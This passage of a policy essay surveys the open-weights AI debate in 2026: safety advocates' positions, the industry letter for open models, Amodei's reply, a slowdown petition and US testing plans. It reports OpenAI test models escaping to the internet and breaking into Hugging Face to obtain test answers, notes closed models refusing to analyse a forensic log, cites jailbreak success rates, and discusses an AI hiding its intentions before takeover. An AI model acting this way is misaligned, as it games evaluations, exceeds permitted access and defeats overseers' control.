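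A newcomer from another technical field found the discussion self-serving. The newcomer wrote that governments had once tried to restrict encryption because criminals would use it, and that companies selling closed AI were now saying open AI would cause mass death. Someone replied that users had found xAI's Grok 3 would give recipes for chemical weapons, and that xAI had hurried to correct it. If the weights had been open, xAI could not have corrected the copies people already had. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest when a company argues against open weights, but self-interest doesn't explain the position of Greenblatt, who expected the deaths and still didn't want a campaign against the releases.

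### Waiting for a warning

Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many safety advocates read, gave similar advice in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) but for a different reason. He was neutral about open weights but thought a campaign against them would use up all the safety movement's political influence and still fail. He argued that governments dislike preparing for a disaster but react strongly after a small one, so safety advocates should save their efforts for dangers that would not be preceded by a smaller disaster.

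Alexander thought an AI takeover would come without warning, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He expected hacking to give some warning, because criminals would do some billions of dollars of damage and governments would then act. He thought the same of bioterrorism, because AI would make an attacker twice as effective before it made one a thousand times as effective, and a poisoning that killed two people instead of one would be enough to cause a panic.

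To show that most bioterrorists are incompetent, Alexander noted that the median death toll of non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. But the median is a poor test of Greenblatt's estimate, which comes almost entirely from a rare disaster. If one attack in a thousand killed 30 million people and the rest killed nobody, the median would still be zero and the average would be 30,000. Alexander acknowledged that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that no small attack may happen in time to serve as a warning. But he thought AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alarm people in any case.

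Alexander's argument requires only that a warning come before the catastrophe and that a government respond to it. Unlike Greenblatt's, it doesn't depend on open models helping safety research. Alexander also had some sympathy for the other side. He thought that if AI becomes central to life, owning a model could make the difference between being free and depending on a few corporations.

### Ngo's case for a delay

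Ngo began from a more favourable view of openness than either of them. In a thread on open-source AI, he argued that decades of success with open software should create a strong presumption in its favour, and that open models had been essential to interpretability research. He worried about the long term because, as AI speeds up science, people will invent new weapons, and defenders can improve their computers and power stations much more easily than they can improve the human body.

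He thought people worried too much about terrorists in particular, and saw a state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions as a more central risk. He also took rogue AI seriously but didn't expect a model to gain much power by spreading itself across the internet. He thought an AI inside an influential institution would be better placed to gain power, and that AI could just as well have closed weights. Here he disagreed with Greenblatt, who gave the ability to spread as one of his reasons for changing sides.

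Ngo thought open models should ideally stay a year or two behind the best closed ones, so that people could study new dangers before everyone had a copy. When he wrote the thread, he thought this was already the case and saw no need for change. If open models seemed likely to catch up, he would require a waiting period before anyone published the weights. For example, a developer might give banks and hospitals three months to build a new model into their defences through a programming interface before releasing the weights. In 2024 OpenAI had suggested something similar for operators of critical infrastructure.

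Ngo credited the idea to Sam Marks but wanted a fixed period, because he feared that an open-ended process would get stuck in bureaucracy and lobbying. A fixed period makes the proposal much easier for open developers to accept than a licence, but it also means that the release goes ahead even if the defenders aren't ready. A few months may be enough to repair software but would help much less against a new virus, as Ngo's own point about the human body implies. In August 2026, Alexander put open models about six months behind the best models, a shorter lag than Ngo had wanted.

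Ngo thought almost everyone agreed on being very careful with models that can design new weapons of mass destruction. He believed safety advocates and accelerationists were fighting mainly over how many rules to impose now, and that the cause was lost trust between them. He had found most people on all sides thoughtful and sincere. His account fits the exchanges on LessWrong but is harder to reconcile with Andreessen, who wanted no barriers to open-source AI whatever its abilities.

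### Mowshowitz on why open models are unsafe

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended SB 1047, used a much harsher slogan as a section heading in *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026: "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". By "unsafe" he means that nobody can enforce a downloaded model's safeguards, not that every release will end in disaster. He also wrote there that people could reasonably decide the danger was worth it, and admitted that models had to become more capable than he had expected before open weights became dangerous.

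In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which Mowshowitz expected to be the most capable open model so far. In *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, he saw about a 10 percent chance that people would regret allowing the release and about a 2 percent chance that it would prove a serious mistake. He thought the most likely result was somewhat more of the ordinary trouble that society can handle. He was far more worried about an open model as good as Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, and expected one within a year.

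He also opposed a ban on Chinese open models that the Trump administration was considering. He was willing to consider keeping them out of critical infrastructure but thought a general ban would be clumsy and would mostly drive business elsewhere. He remarked that the people who really want to ban open models are never the ones others suspect, since the people who wrote safety bills had taken care to spare open models. That claim fits SB 1047's final text better than its first version.

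Like Alexander, Mowshowitz expects smaller disasters before a complete loss of control. But he doubts that governments will react until people get badly hurt, and he fears that they will then resort to mass surveillance. If dangerous models are already on millions of computers, monitoring everyone may be the only way to stop their misuse. He therefore thinks that withholding a dangerous model would leave people freer than publishing it. Advocates of open weights also appeal to freedom, but they usually see control over models as the threat to it. Mowshowitz's argument assumes that governments could carry out such surveillance.

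Mowshowitz liked a suggestion that companies let outside researchers examine a model's insides without putting the weights online, to keep the benefits for research. That would provide much of what Greenblatt wanted from openness. It would do less for public awareness, and researchers would depend on companies whose products they might criticise. If companies send researchers the files themselves, the weights can leak, as happened with the first Llama.

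Filtered training data held up well enough in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment that "nothing can fix this" is probably too strong a claim for some dangers. Stephen Casper, who helped lead that work, still warned in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*, that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. He now considers open models the most important place to apply research on safeguards. Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and wanted the law to be able to stop a release. They have also worked with Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, an open-model company, on a paper by Bommasani, Nrusimha and colleagues about managing the risks of open models.

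### EleutherAI and Connor Leahy

Some safety advocates published models themselves. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2, a student named Connor Leahy reverse-engineered it. In July 2020, according to a copy of his Wikipedia biography, he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao to reproduce GPT-3. The group published a large collection of training text in December 2020 and a language model, GPT-Neo, in March 2021.

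EleutherAI released its models partly so that alignment researchers outside the large companies could study them. Leahy later insisted that it had never had a policy of publishing everything. It aimed not to release anything that would advance the most capable AI, and it delayed or withheld some discoveries because they might be dangerous. Leahy founded Conjecture, a safety research company, to keep its models private by default and publish one only if it found a reason to. EleutherAIVcontinued its open work.

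Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now the US executive director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. The podcast Modern CTO introduced an interview with him by saying that banning superintelligence outright might be the safest path. Such a ban would apply to closed models as much as open ones, so the campaign isn't specifically against publishing weights.

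Leahy says his rule stayed much the same, though he may seem to have changed sides. By his account, he always thought that publishing a model was acceptable only if it didn't advance the most powerful AI. EleutherAI's releases support him to some extent, because the group was trying to reproduce a model that OpenAI already had, but people often describe their past as more consistent than it was. Of his former colleagues, Gao joined OpenAI, while Stella Biderman stayed with EleutherAI and kept publishing open models. All three have worked on understanding AI systems or making them safer, so that interest alone didn't determine their choices about releasing weights.

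### How common these views are

Alexander wrote that most safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights and that he knew of none that made opposing them its main cause, though he said he might have missed some. The record partly supports him. Holly Elmore and the Center for AI Policy had both opposed some releases, but both were also campaigning for wider controls on AI.

The best survey evidence is old and doesn't directly measure how many safety researchers support or oppose release. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts to judge 50 things that leading AI companies might do, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, about two months after the Llama leak. One statement was that companies shouldn't open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that doing so is sufficiently safe.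 Forty-three agreed, 29 of them strongly, and seven (13.7 percent) disagreed. The rate of disagreement was about three times the average for the 50 statements, so this was one of the more disputed ones.

That result doesn't show how many safety researchers would oppose a particular release. Greenblatt, Ngo and Mowshowitz could probably all accept some version of the statement, because it doesn't define "powerful" or "sufficiently safe". Schuett and colleagues suspected that support was lower than for other safety measures because the wording was too general. They originally titled the item "No open-sourcing", but changed this to "no unsafe open-sourcing" in the paper to avoid misunderstanding. About half the respondents worked for AI companies, and the researchers warned that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. They didn't ask whether safety advocates should campaign against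 releases.

Other evidence from the time suggests that experts worried more about later models than about those already available to download. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the research literature, called the debate unsettled but said the prevailing view was that publishing models posed no significant risk at that point. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 policy paper on highly capable models, said in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* that people broadly agreed it might one day do so. Özcan and colleagues later proposed sorting models into tiers and deciding how openly to release each one based on how safe its developer had shown it to be. They complained that people often treat openness as a goal in itself.

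Some people who expect to end up opposing open models regret it. In *Public Weights?*, written in response to the Llama 2 experiment, Jeff Kaufman guessed that people without a language model would have done considerably worse at planning to obtain the virus, although a prediction market gave that only a 17 percent chance. He thought open models would make such attacks significantly easier within a few years, and that some troll or zealot would eventually use them for one. This made him sad, because open weights were only beginning to give ordinary people access to the technology.

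There seems to be no published survey on whether safety researchers would oppose the release of a current open model or campaign against it. The claim that many researchers tolerate or welcome open weights therefore rests on individual statements like these. Nearly all of these statements come from people who write for LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or their own blogs, and researchers who never post may think differently.

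## The July 2026 letter for open weights and Anthropic's refusal to sign

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that on Moonshot's own tests K3 generally did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and worse than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Demand was so heavy that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days.

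Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, called K3 clearly the strongest open model yet. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he estimated that open models had been six to nine months behind the best closed ones and were now three to five months behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap at four months or more and probably about six. In 2024, commenters had told NTIA the gap was between eight months and two years.

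On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most capable Chinese models. The year before, officials had considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American users who had no licence. They had also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left. Within days, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials were defending open models but accusing Moonshot of copying Claude Fable by distillation, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was threatening sanctions.

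On Friday 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict open models. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* counted 25 companies at first, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, but Anthropic didn't. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on Monday 27 July, the day K3's weights came out. On Tuesday, employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down if that became necessary.

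### The case for open weights in the letter

The signatories argued that open models let businesses use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task, and that competition among suppliers keeps costs down. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a software company that signed the letter, made the same point about Chinese models, saying they could "apply some price pressure" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

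K3 supports this only partly. Even at 4 bits per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, so most customers have to rent access from a company with the hardware. Mowshowitz noted that Moonshot charged only modestly less than the leading closed developers, because running such a large model is expensive. But now that the weights are public, any hosting company can offer K3 and try to undercut the others. That also helps Moonshot, which was short of computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company benefit from computers that others have paid for.

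Someone still has to pay to train open models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), reported in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4 percent of the money. That is a bargain for customers, but it suggests that many developers will struggle to recover their costs. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised this problem in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), pointing out that open-source software depends mainly on volunteers' time, whereas training a model also takes a lot of expensive hardware and energy. The signatories proposed public money as part of the answer, asking the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared data and tools.

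They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Anthropic's own models were a recent example. In June, after a dispute over a security vulnerability, the government imposed export controls that forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic had defended itself at the time with much the same argument. A business running a downloaded model wouldn't have lost it, but officials also couldn't take K3 offline if they found a serious danger in it.

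Willison was surprised by the letter's defence of distillation. The signatories called it a common technique in a long tradition of learning from existing technology, and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The White House drew almost the same distinction when Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, praised legitimate distillation and condemned covert, industrial distillation.

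The letter doesn't mention Moonshot, so its signatories could condemn unlawful distillation without saying whether K3 was a case of it. Mowshowitz thought Moonshot had clearly distilled Claude, and one tester found that K3 claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. But Mowshowitz didn't think distillation explained most of K3's ability, and Lambert thought its contribution was small at most.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) signed the letter three years after Marc Andreessen called for no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. The letter opposes "premature restrictions", which leaves room for later ones, but it doesn't specify when a restriction would stop being premature. It discusses misuse mainly as a computer security problem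 and doesn't mention biological weapons or AI escaping human control.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On security, the signatories argued that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability. Earlier in July, for example, Hugging Face had discovered that an AI agent had used a malicious dataset to break into its systems, and had stolen credentials and moved through several internal networks over a weekend.

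Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. They first tried closed models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff then used GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.AI. The analysis took hours instead of days, and because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, staff didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

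On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some of their refusals switched off. The models found an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

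This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose refusals they control. It is weaker evidence that the weights have to be public, because closed developers can give trusted security teams a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access afterwards. But Hugging Face would have needed it in advance, and would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

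The episode also supports the signatories' point that closed models aren't automatically safe. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* presented it as a live test of Amodei's warning that nobody can recall open weights, but OpenAI hadn't published the weights of either model. OpenAI's decision afterward to deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict access to it is more relevant to that warning, because the developer of an open model can't do this to other people's copies. Artzi noted another advantage of closed models, that Hugging Face knew whom to hold responsible.

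K3 was much worse at hacking than the best closed models. The British and American governments' AI testing centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights came out. According to TechInformed, K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In 41 tasks on part of Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average. K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network, but the network was designed with a way in and had no defenders.

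K3's safeguards were weak even before anyone could remove them. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that they failed to stop the model from helping with attacks during the government tests. The release therefore gave attackers a somewhat better open model, but one still well short of matching what OpenAI's models had just done by accident.

### Who signed

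Many of the signatories had obvious reasons to support open models. Nvidia sells chips that run them, a16z invests in companies that make them, Hugging Face hosts them, and EleutherAI publishes its own. Goodfire, which does interpretability research, benefits from models whose internals it can study.

OpenAI's and Google's signatures are more surprising because both companies sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. But signing didn't oblige them to publish anything. The technology writer Siegler noted that the letter only asks the government not to ban open weights and doesn't present them as the only way forward. Siegler found Meta's and Microsoft's signatures awkward too, since Meta was keeping its main models closed at the time and Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI. Forlini suggested that OpenAI's real worry was the government deciding which models companies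 may sell. OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

OpenAI and Google had also come under pressure to sign. They abstained at first, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 19 July David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he hadn't taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, and Mowshowitz didn't believe OpenAI or Anthropic was behind the plans. One anonymous source can't settle whether the companies sought a ban, but the accusation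 gave them good reason to sign regardless of their views.

Not signing is also weak evidence. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, isn't on Microsoft's list of signatories, but it had released its first model with open weights on 15 July. It was also a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July to promote open models as a means of defence.

### Amodei's reply

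In the reply, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about his two main fears.

His greater fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger did not depend on whether the developer published the weights. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security services.

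His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning they might not do what people want. Here he thought open models could be riskier than closed ones, because their developers give up control of them. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

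He proposed three measures instead:

- **Chips.** The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on smuggling.
- **Distillation.** It should deter distillation on an industrial scale, which he thought could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- **Testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He thought this would have to be global and that China might cooperate, at least on biological weapons.

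Amodei had already called for chip controls after DeepSeek released R1. Like chip controls, a crackdown on distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, whether or not those companies published their weights. Chip controls also reduce Nvidia's sales, while the testing rule would apply to Anthropic's own models.

Amodei's denial that he wants a ban on open models is consistent with his earlier proposals, but the compulsory testing he supported could still block particular open releases, as SB 1047 might have done. If a model could help make a biological weapon once someone removed its refusals, a regulator might let the developer sell access through a closed service with filters but forbid it to publish the weights. Amodei didn't say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. He wanted testing to establish whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned new training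 methods that might make them safer.

He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed with two claims he read in it, that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His reading slightly overstates the letter, which says openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and doesn't directly compare the gains to defenders and attackers. But the letter gives no example of a field in which attackers might gain more.

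Amodei gave an example from biology. He worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when a government hurries, as with the COVID vaccines. This danger is still unproven, and Amodei presented it as something to test for. If it is real, the experience of Hugging Face's security team is little reassurance, because it involved only computers.

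Krikorian criticised the argument that closed developers can cut off access, writing that they can do this only to their own customers and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. The last claim isn't entirely true, since OpenAI and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using OpenAI's models by early 2024. But Krikorian was right that most companies publishing the strongest open models are beyond Washington's reach, a point that is also part of Amodei's case for chip controls.

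### Dean Ball and the meaning of acceleration

Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models. By July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and a few days after K3's launch he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". He argued that if customers can get a nearly equal model cheaply, the leading closed companies earn less, and investors put less money into the huge data centres that stronger models need.

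Ball thought that if open models came to dominate, private companies might no longer be able to pay for training, and the state would have to provide AI as a public service. He called this "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape". He recalled that when he was in government, a surprising number of self-described accelerationists had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at public expense and give them away.

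Lambert agreed that open models would slow the leading companies down, but he welcomed this. He thought slower progress on the most powerful models would give people more time to deal with new dangers, while cheap open models would help businesses use AI. Mowshowitz was less sure whether open models would slow progress or speed it up, because they also help other developers catch up.

If Ball and Lambert are right, people who want the most powerful AI as soon as possible have a reason to oppose open weights, and people who want it later have a reason to support open weights. This is the opposite of how the two camps are usually described. The confusion arises partly because "accelerating AI" can mean building stronger models or spreading existing ones, and open release may slow the first while speeding up the second.

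Ball's post brought a furious response, mostly from people who read it as lobbying for his employer. He had also predicted that the administration would discourage regulated companies from using Chinese models by issuing vague warnings about them, and some critics took this as a recommendation. According to Mowshowitz, Ball opposed a ban. Ball responded by quoting his own statement from more than two years earlier that a day might come when the most advanced AI "really is too dangerous to open source". He thought that day was approaching but hadn't arrived, and that he himself might accept the risk of models like K3.

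Ball set out that condition long before K3, so he didn't invent it to suit OpenAI. He judged that models had nearly met it after he joined the company, and that judgement does suit OpenAI. But his view changed as models became more capable, which is what the issue-specific reading predicts. He also still stood by his work on the Action Plan.

Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, signed the letter, and he thought that even an open release of Anthropic's Mythos would have done relatively little harm. But he expected stronger models to be more dangerous, and thought it would be much safer if the best ones stayed closed for several months before open models matched them. Richard Ngo had wanted a longer gap for similar reasons. Lambert opposed heavy regulation because he thought it would delay open models only slightly and make people complacent. He wanted governments to invest urgently in their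 own ability to test models.

Mowshowitz was more worried about later models than about K3, and complained that nobody was routinely testing open models for biological risks.

### The petition and its signatories

"Pacing the Frontier" is mainly about AI that does AI research. Its signatories warned that such systems could improve faster than people can understand or control them, and that any company or country would lose too much by slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means for a slowdown, but didn't ask for the slowdown itself. The text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, doesn't mention open weights.

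Many of the people who signed the petition worked for companies that had just signed the letter. A copy of the petition's list from 28 July, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names and anonymous entries. At least 588 of these people, or 52 percent, worked for companies that had signed the letter: 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google, 62 for Meta, and at least one each for Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, EleutherAI and the start-up humans&. Another 533 worked for Anthropic. OpenAI also endorsed the petition as a company, so it officially supported both documents.

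The signers included Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ball also signed, saying that he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary but that it would be negligent not to plan for one. Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI who now works at OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race" that he wanted to slow.

The signatures don't represent the views of everyone at these companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI division had signed by the evening of 28 July. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed with one another. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague, Joshua Achiam, hoped that any new powers wouldn't be excessive.

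Someone can consistently support both documents, wanting a way to slow down the most powerful models and also wanting the government to leave weaker open ones alone. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed the petition partly because he feared that a badly designed pause would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, which is also one of the letter's concerns. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that if rules covered only public models, the most advanced abilities might move into private systems that few people could examine.

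The two aims become harder to combine as open models catch up. If the leading companies paused for six months and Moonshot didn't, by Lambert's estimate an open model could match theirs before the pause ended. That assumes Moonshot could keep up its pace without a stronger model to learn from, which Mowshowitz doubted. Even so, a slowdown that excluded the developers of open models might not last long, so it would probably need their agreement and China's. OpenAI seems to have recognised at least part of this, because its endorsement mentioned working with "the open-source community".

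### Self-interest on every side

Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights. Artzi complained that self-interest had taken over the debate on all sides. OpenAI and Anthropic can justify their enormous valuations only if customers keep paying for closed models. Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi added that even Hugging Face, after the intrusion, had asked OpenAI for $100 million that would apparently benefit Hugging Face's own platform.

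Artzi applied the same test to academics, who support open models because their research depends on them, and admitted to being one of these academics. Artzi also disclosed a job at Google DeepMind and deliberately left Google out of the discussion. That was honest, but Google is one of the most interesting cases because it sells closed models and signed the letter.

Self-interest explains Nvidia's and Replit's positions well enough, but not why OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic refused. Both companies sold access to closed models and were preparing to go public, and restrictions on open models would have helped both. The letter committed OpenAI to very little and relieved it of an embarrassing accusation. Anthropic could have signed for the same reasons. Its refusal added to its quarrels with developers and officials, which Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes.

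Anthropic's refusal to sign is some evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote about safety, but it is not conclusive, because the doubts he raised about open models also help Anthropic sell closed ones. His rejection of a ban on open models is stronger evidence, since a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

Artzi's main complaint was that arguments about motives distract from harder questions, such as how much the Chinese state supports the companies that give models away. That is hard to tell from outside China, but Artzi thought an industrial policy was likely. In the week of K3's launch, President Xi Jinping publicly called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. If China keeps funding strong free models, American companies will have to compete with them almost everywhere, even if the US government bans the models at home.

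## Whether open models should be tested like closed ones, August–December 2026

On 4 August 2026 the White House showed the leading AI companies a plan for testing powerful models before release. The plan covered closed American models but not open ones. Eight days earlier, Dario Amodei had asked for compulsory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### The White House framework

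The plan followed an executive order of 2 June, which lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. According to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), a developer would submit a model under the plan if it was American, closed, and state of the art on standard tests of cybersecurity and hacking. Open models from American companies such as Nvidia were exempt.

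Submission is voluntary, but industry executives thought skipping the tests would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. Ramkumar's sources expected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to take part, and thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to. The definition of "state of the art" was loose enough for a company and the White House to disagree about whether a model qualified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, so outsiders knew its contents only from people who had spoken to journalists.

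*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to reduce the security risks of powerful AI without regulating so heavily that the United States lost the technology race to China. It also notes that open models were not yet as capable as the top American ones. This gap is probably the best argument for the exemption, but the argument gets weaker as open models catch up.

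Another problem is that the test for inclusion depends on how a model ranks against others. Suppose a closed model is the best at hacking in April, and officials test it. In September an open model matches it, but by then closed companies have better models. The open model is not state of the art, so it might escape testing even without the exemption, although it can do everything that worried officials in April. Xinhua reported that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped, which would help if officials judged the jump by what a model can do.

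The plan also didn't cover the strongest open models, because they are Chinese. American officials can still test those, as they did when UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. So governments can test an open model before release much as they test a closed one, at least if its developer offers it as a service first. But the American government couldn't make Moonshot wait for the results.

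The administration said little else about open models in August. That month it published a strategy for national security technology that listed 15 critical areas, with 12 subfields under AI. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software in the strategy's 24 pages, a year after the AI Action Plan had devoted a section to open models. The strategy's lists weren't meant to be complete, and the office that wrote it still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

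### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's study

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. The delay was a much shorter version of the waiting period Richard Ngo had proposed.

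GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The company used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks to improve this ability, so the company must have expected some improvement.

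Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai argued for publishing on the grounds that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. The company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's Mythos, which only approved organisations could use. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model at 320 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes, about a ninth of what K3 needs, so far more people can afford to run GLM-5.3.

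In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), and reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at such work. Simple ways of getting round its safeguards succeeded between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated attacks, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that defenders could use it as well.

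Stricter safeguards would have only slightly delayed a determined attacker who had the weights, so the comparison of safeguards matters less than the fact that people can now download a model that can do this work.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had an obvious interest in the result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, and $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) points to the "substantial commercial interests" in the dispute, which set Amodei against Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who wants more American open models.

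Testers with no closed model to sell also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. On 17 September, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had already judged it the most capable open model at hacking. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for any open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Readers therefore don't have to trust Anthropic to accept its account of what the model can do. But GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten attacks, so it is still far from being able to break into every system.

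### Lambert's reply and "Black October"

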